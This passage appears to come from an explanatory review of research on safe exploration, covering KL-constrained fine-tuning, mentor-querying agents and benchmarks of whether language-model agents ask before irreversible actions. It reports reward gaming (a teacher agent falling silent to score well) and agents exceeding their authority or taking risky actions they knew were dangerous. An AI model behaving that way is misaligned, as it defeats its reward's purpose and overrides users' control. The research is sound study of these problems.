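A few such policies are enough. Suppose 20 of them and the real expert are all drawn at random from the same pool. Each of the 21 is equally likely to be the first to disagree with the policy in use, so the expert disagrees before all the others at most one time in 21. Goel and colleagues use this to guarantee that the learner rarely stops in the familiar environment, and that in the new one it does little worse than the expert before it stops.

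The calculation ignores what happens after the agent stops. This is reasonable for a car that can pull over, but less so for a car in the fast lane of a motorway or an aircraft in flight.

### Staying close to an imitation of a person

Developers also use imitation to constrain reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to predict human text. Reinforcement learning then trains it to earn reward, with a penalty or limit on how far it may move from the original model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this was then standard practice for leading language models. They argue that the constraint may fail in new situations, because it keeps the agent close to a model that imitates people rather than to the people themselves.

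Developers measure the distance between the agent and the original model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average evidence an observer would get from the agent's actions that the agent, rather than the original model, chose them. If the agent always takes an action that the original model would take with probability b, the distance is ln(1/b), measured in nats. For an action with a probability of 1 in 22,000, the distance is about 10 nats.

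An agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitation of a person, and the person a small divergence from the imitation, while the agent's divergence from the person is infinite. Suppose the person would never press a certain button, but the imitation is uncertain about this and gives pressing it a probability of 1 percent. The KL divergence from the person to the imitation is only 0.01. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitation has zero divergence from it, but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes presses the button. If pressing the button brings reward, the agent can press it every time with a divergence from the imitation of only 4.6 nats per decision.

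More data about the person need not close this gap. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours simple ones. For any explanation of how the person behaves, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and then predicts that the person will do whatever brings the most reward. If it takes 20 extra bits to describe this change, the second explanation is about a million times less probable than the first. Data from before the event cannot change this ratio, since both explanations predict the same behaviour until then. An agent with a total budget of about 14 nats (20 × ln 2) could therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward by any means.

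The trick works best with events that are both new and simple to describe, and Cohen and colleagues show that such events run out extremely slowly. Their example is self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

No real language model is such an ideal imitator, so they tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral. An agent built on Mixtral played a teacher in written conversations with a student, also played by Mixtral. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. Each conversation was 256 tokens long, and the agent could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats in total.

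When the agent was allowed to diverge from the original model by up to 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then replied with silence too, which the scoring program rated as neutral, and a neutral score was apparently easier to get than a happy student. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. After that, the original model also predicted silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent also fell silent, but less reliably. Another language model compared the transcripts and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89 percent of cases.

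Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who stays silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent had moved further from human teachers than from the model that imitated them. Making the conversations longer with the same total budget did not make silence rarer, so a small average distance per word is little reassurance. The experiment shows that an agent can switch to a simple, inhuman habit while staying close to the imitative model, but not that it would do anything dangerous this way.

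Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the agent close to the cautious imitator from 2021. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the true demonstrator does, provided the true model is in its top set, so an agent that stays close to it stays at least as close to the person. In the example above, the imitator would give the button probability zero, and no budget would let the agent choose it. They describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

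Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the cautious imitator for a large model. One could compare several trained models, but they might all miss the same possibility, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible. The agent would also sometimes refuse to act, and would achieve less than it could if it acted in ways no person would.

### An agent that learns fear from a few examples

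While cloning shows an agent what to do, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* to show one what to avoid, as a frightened monkey does for its young. Their agent moves through Sidewalk, a simulated street scene that it sees only part of, and earns a reward if it reaches a goal. A wrong move can end the episode without any penalty or explanation, which represents death. An agent that learns only from rewards therefore gets no signal that dying is worse than any other way of failing.

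The researchers prepared 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety, each three steps long. In the dangerous examples the agent approached the fatal state, and in the safe ones it moved in some other direction. A neural network with a memory stored these examples as if they were lessons from a parent. While the agent was learning the task, the network compared the agent's last three views with the stored examples. If they resembled a dangerous example closely enough, the agent received a negative reward, a kind of artificial fear. The researchers varied how close the resemblance had to be, and also tested an earlier version that compared single images instead of sequences.

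Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The averages come from five runs of 1,000 episodes each:

| Agent | Average episode length | Average fear penalty per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |

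With a low or medium fear threshold, the agent lasted 12 to 18 percent longer than one without fear. It learned the fear from examples of approaching the danger, with no penalty for dying. With the highest threshold, only a near-perfect match caused fear, and the agent lasted slightly less time than the one without fear.

The fear of single images taught the agent to seek out the fatal state. It penalised the agent by about half a point per step almost everywhere, and the quickest way to end the penalty was to end the episode. A fear that is too general can evidently be worse than none if the learner's only aim is to minimise the total penalty.

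None of the agents learned to perform the task well. The highest average reward was 0.001, while a method that started from a good policy had reached 0.77 in earlier work. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the low rewards mainly to the learning algorithm, which explores too little to find the goal. But the results leave open whether an agent with this kind of fear can be both safe and useful, since an agent can also survive by avoiding everything. Sanchez and colleagues also compare the low threshold to an anxiety disorder, in which people fear too many things that resemble a real danger, but average episode length is weak evidence for that comparison.

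The 38 dangerous examples supply what an expert's recordings lack, but someone has to know where the fatal states are and be able to show the way towards them. This is harmless in a simulation. The researchers also fixed the value of the lessons in advance, so a mistaken warning would have affected the agent just as much as a correct one.

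## AI agents that ask a mentor before acting

Sanchez and colleagues could show their agent what to avoid because they knew where the fatal states in the simulated street were. In an unfamiliar environment, there may be no one who knows this in advance. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the simplest version of this difficulty, which they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no evidence about which is which.

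No method of choosing solves this problem. The usual measure of failure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy, such as the best possible one. Suppose each step in heaven gives a reward of 1, each step in hell gives 0, and the agent runs for T steps. If it picks the first action with probability p, its expected regret is (1 − p)T when that action leads to heaven and pT when it leads to hell. Whatever p is, at least one of these is T/2 or more. Running for longer doesn't help, because the agent learns which action was good only when it can no longer switch.

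Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem. Some results assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, or that it returns to the start at regular intervals. Others judge the agent only by how well it does from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent permanently stuck in a terrible state succeeds, since no available action would do better. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

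### Why thorough exploration ends in destruction

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, as time passes, its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that an agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment (every environment a computer program could simulate) will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

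An agent is "incapacitated" if, after some point, it never again has a recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, even with a small fixed probability. A chess program is incapacitated from the start, but Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability to become incapacitated.

The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, which the researchers call the No Heaven Assumption. The proof then runs as follows:

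1. Suppose the agent has tried some plan n times and never tries it again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until somebody carries out the plan once more, after which every reward is maximal forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well.
3. In the imaginary environment, an agent that never repeats the plan stays far below the best possible reward. An agent that must become optimal in every computable environment therefore has to keep trying the plan, without end.
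4. As long as destruction remains possible, some plan has at least a small probability ε of causing it. The agent's chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero.

One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing a lot.

The theorem concerns an infinite future and does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. It also applies only to agents held to an extreme standard, since few designers would require a robot to be prepared for a world in which the thousandth jump off a roof brings unending reward. The main lesson is that an agent that can die should not aim for eventual optimality in every environment.

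An agent can avoid this outcome by giving up on unpromising experiments. AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises the reward it expects given its beliefs, may do so. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing at first but may switch permanently to giving 1 at some unknown time. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, it assigns a probability of at least 102/103 to the switch never happening, and trying again is no longer worthwhile. The agent stays out of danger but may miss something good, as a rat does when it refuses new foods.

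### Mentee, an agent that lets a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor chooses the action when Mentee defers, and otherwise Mentee does whatever it expects to bring the most reward. It starts with a set of possible environments and a set of possible mentor policies, each with a prior probability, and updates these probabilities from what it observes.

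Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. For every length of time m, it estimates how much its beliefs would change if the mentor acted for m steps. This expected information gain is G(m, k), where k says how many steps ago the period began, from 0 to m − 1. The probability of deferring is

Σ_m Σ_k [1 / (m²(m + 1))] × min(1, ηG(m, k)/m),

where η sets how readily Mentee asks. The weights add up to 1, with half of the total on periods of a single step and a sixth on periods of two. If η = 0.1 and one step by the mentor would be worth 2 bits of information, that period contributes 0.1 to the probability. Including periods that began earlier gives the mentor a chance to finish a longer sequence of actions.

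Cohen and colleagues proved that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and it would eventually exceed that amount if it kept deferring at a steady rate. They also proved that Mentee's expected future reward eventually at least matches the mentor's. By then Mentee can accurately predict the results of both policies, so it would change its own if the mentor's were better.

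Mentee was tested on a grid of 100 cells, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. Some cells at least five moves from the start gave a reward of 1 with 75 percent probability. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps. The mentor helped it avoid traps but taught it little about finding rewards, which Mentee did mostly through its own planning.

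The researchers concede that Mentee is safe only while exploring. When it acts for itself, it may generalise badly from what it has learned and walk into a trap. The reward guarantee would still hold, because it compares Mentee with a mentor that takes over from Mentee's current position, and the mentor could do no better from inside the trap.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, tried to make the agent's own actions safe as well. Their agent does the following at each step:

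1. It ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover more than a share β of its belief.
2. It finds the plan with the best worst case, meaning the highest value for the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts.
3. It picks one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and works out what the mentor would earn.
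4. It defers if the mentor would earn more than the plan's worst case by a random margin, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

Suppose an agent believes with probability 0.9 that a shortcut is worth 0.9, and with probability 0.08 that it is worth nothing. The usual route is worth 0.6 either way. An agent that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, which is worth at least 0.81 on average. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent has to consider both models. It prefers the usual route, because the worst case there is 0.6, compared with 0 for the shortcut.

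Cohen and Hutter proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. The proof again uses an imaginary environment. For any such event, one model matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No evidence can count against this model until the event occurs. If β is high enough, the agent always takes the model into account, so any plan that immediately causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero.

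The designers don't have to describe the disaster, or even think of it. But the required pessimism is extreme. The chance that the agent causes the event is at most

(1 − β) / (cw),

where w is the prior probability of the true model and c is the prior probability of its "hell" version divided by w. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping this chance below 1 percent requires β to be above 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act for a long time at first would help, because the agent would then start out more confident in the true model.

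This protection also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once causes a small spill and rewards continue, that refutes the model in which spills end all reward, and the theorem no longer protects against the agent causing one. The theorem doesn't distinguish disasters from harmless novelties either, so the agent may avoid both.

Like Mentee, the pessimistic agent asks the mentor for help less and less often and eventually does at least as well as the mentor would from the agent's current position. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions with rewards of 1 and 0.5, the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter say that one can compute the agent's choices only if its set of possible models is very simple.

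### How one question can settle Heaven or Hell

Kosoy gets a stronger guarantee by assuming more about the mentor, which the paper calls an advisor. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have some minimum probability of choosing the best action in every state. There are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and each hypothesis describes both the environment and the advisor's behavior in it.

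At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its beliefs, and plans as if it were true. Before acting, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the planned action. If so, the action can't lead to a trap, because the advisor never enters one. If not, the agent normally lets the advisor act. The agent still runs a small risk because it discards hypotheses that become too improbable.

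In the Heaven or Hell problem, the agent needs to ask its advisor only once. If the advisor picks the first action, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that this action leads to hell, because the advisor would never choose an action that did. The agent can take that action without help from then on.

Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a given state only if it has seen the mentor take that action in that state. The actual rule is slightly looser, because one demonstration may rule out enough hypotheses to show that other actions are safe too.

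Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so the agent can far outperform an advisor that is always safe but rarely optimal. If the agent plans over a horizon of H steps, regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of times it defers to the advisor grows at most in proportion to H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, ignoring constants, the limits are about 32,000 units of reward and 32 requests for help. But the constants matter, because both limits also grow with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N^(3/2). With 1,000 hypotheses, each limit would be multiplied by more than 30,000, and the limit on regret would exceed all the reward the agent could earn.

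### Avoiding a catastrophe at every step

In the real world an agent may never see exactly the same state twice, so a list of states that the mentor has handled safely is of limited use. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent rely on similar situations instead. They first consider an agent whose only goal is to avoid an irreparable mistake. If μ_t is the probability of avoiding one at step t, given that none has happened before, the agent tries to maximise the product

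μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T,

which is its chance of getting through all T steps. Most theory adds up the results of each step instead, and this can hide a serious risk. An agent with a 1 in 1,000 risk at each of 1,000 steps scores 999 out of 1,000 if one adds the probabilities, but its chance of surviving is only 37 percent.

Their main assumption is that knowledge transfers between similar states. Suppose the agent is in state x and takes the action that the mentor would take in another state, x′. The probability of avoiding catastrophe may then differ from what the mentor's action for x would give by at most

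L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. If L = 0.1 and the states are 0.02 apart, borrowing the mentor's answer adds at most 0.002 to the risk. The 2025 paper gives the example of an X-ray on which a spot measures 3 millimetres or 3.1 millimetres. The risk of cancer is probably similar in both cases, if the spots are alike in other ways.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues proved that if an agent asks about an ever smaller share of its steps, there are cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. Suppose the possible situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, but which one varies unpredictably. The other action's chance of causing a catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent that has to guess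 runs an average risk of about 1 in 80,000 per step, but over a million steps its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 270,000.

To rule out such cases, they also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that an ordinary algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. Their agent runs such an algorithm, which proposes an action at each step. The agent then finds the most similar past state in which the mentor took that action. If even that state is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. This rule is much like the "copy when uncertain" strategy in animals. The agent also asks at random from time to time so that the algorithm keeps learning. The algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar states prevents any one mistake from being too dangerous.

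As the planned number of steps grows, this agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks the mentor. If one number is enough to describe a state, then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the extra risk over a million steps is about 1 percent and the agent asks about 100,000 times.

### The price of also earning reward

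In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this approach to agents that must also earn reward. They measure regret by starting the mentor and the agent in the same place, letting each follow its own path, and comparing their total rewards. An agent that goes to hell while the mentor goes to heaven has a regret of T − 1, so this measure counts the loss from a trap, which Mentee's guarantee does not.

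Both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, so an agent with enough time does almost as well as the mentor while rarely needing help. Each is at most proportional to

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions, meaning how many separate quantities describe a state. An irreparable mistake can cost up to T steps of reward, so the limit on regret is roughly T times the limit on the extra risk of such a mistake.

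The table again ignores constants and logarithms. Each step is worth at most one unit of reward.

| Dimensions | Limit on regret, and on questions, over a million steps | Steps needed before the limit falls to one question in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10^22 |

With ten dimensions, the agent may have to ask the mentor about more than half of its million steps, and the guarantee still allows it to lose more than half of the reward. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about 37 weeks of 40 hours to answer the questions. These numbers rise so fast with the number of dimensions because the agent needs examples close to every state it might meet. Ten examples can cover a line at intervals of a tenth, but a ten-dimensional space needs ten billion to be covered that finely.

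These are upper limits, and an agent may do much better in practice. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting with a set of examples could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

### What the mentor and the agent have to get right

All these guarantees depend on the mentor being safe, because an agent that only matches a careless mentor is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues (2024) suggest that if no almost perfectly safe mentor exists for a task, it may be better not to use AI for it.

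The mentor must also be available whenever the agent needs help. For example, a person who can take over an aircraft must be on board or in contact, and react in time. For situations without a mentor, Plaut and colleagues suggest learning from accidents that are bad but not catastrophic, much as northern quolls learned to avoid toads after eating one too small to kill them.

An agent with a good mentor still has to know when to ask. The 2025 algorithm needs to measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to perfectly detecting inputs unlike anything seen before, which they call a major open problem. Mentee, Kosoy's agent and the pessimistic agent don't need to measure distance, but the truth must be among the possibilities they consider from the start. If it isn't, they may be certain in situations where they should ask.

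The mentor chooses an action itself instead of judging the agent's plan, so it doesn't have to recognise every danger. Other designs let a person watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer that approach if the person can reliably spot danger, since it interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But they think that in complex environments a person might not notice that a long, unfamiliar sequence of actions is dangerous, even though that person would never carry it out themselves.

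A mentor with a good record may not do well in every state in which the agent asks for help. For example, a surgeon who never makes a certain cut has no practice in repairing it, so an agent that asks for help after making that cut may be asking too late. Kosoy's proof rules this out by assuming that the advisor avoids traps from every state.

### Whether current agents ask

Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. Most agents in use today are language models with tools for sending messages, editing files or making purchases. Whether they check with the user before doing something irreversible depends on their training and instructions.

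In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) tested ten models from five families on 156 short scenarios. In one, a user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a thumbnail to the trash, where it can be recovered for 30 days, or delete it permanently. The model must choose whether to act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

Models chose to act less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model. These figures are rough, because about half of the pairs of scenarios that varied reversibility or the stakes also changed something else. When three computer-science students judged the same scenarios, the models acted in 20 to 59 percent of the cases where most of the students would not have, and held back in 19 to 29 percent of the cases where most of the students would have acted.

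Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. The models could still ask the user a question, but each did so less often than when it only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements, but ended only 4.2 percent of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40 to 6.7 percent. The task version didn't mention permission or show the model a proposed action, and it's unclear from the experiment which difference mattered. Pochampally also cites 2025 work by Tang and colleagues in which agents carried out risky actions that they recognised as dangerous when asked directly.

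Clear rules help a great deal. Pochampally gave three of the models written policies on when to act and when to ask, and they made the right choice 97 to 100 percent of the time. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) includes a similar rule, under which an agent can edit files and run tests freely but must check with the user before actions that are destructive, hard to reverse or visible to others. Approval for an action in one situation doesn't extend to every other situation.

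Agents with a memory can lose this distinction. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file from a development machine, and the agent asks for confirmation. The user replies that it doesn't need to check, so the agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions". In a later task, the user asks the agent to remove a step that restores the access policy of a storage system. Without the saved note, the agent asked first and did nothing unsafe in any of ten trials. The note, however, records a preference against asking. By the standard of Plaut and colleagues, the two situations are too different for permission in one to be much evidence of permission in the other.

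Many agents get their tools from servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to other software. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) estimates that 90 percent of the destructive tools on these servers have no confirmation step on the server side, with an uncertainty range of 82 to 95 percent. For those tools, whether anyone asks the user before acting depends on the agent and the program that runs it.

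AuthorizationBench, another 2026 test that Pochampally describes, used 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents had exceeded their authority. The tested agents exceeded theirs in 10.5 to 26.6 percent of runs, depending on the model and the set-up. They did so less often if they had asked the user first, but this is a correlation, and the agents that asked may have been more careful in general.

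A question protects the user only if the user gives the right answer, and when an agent asks for approval, the user has to see what is wrong with its plan. In DelegationBench, 120 of the questions were simple requests for permission, and the agents went ahead in 117 of those cases after an automatic "yes". Mentee would instead have left the decision to the user, who might have avoided a danger without noticing it.
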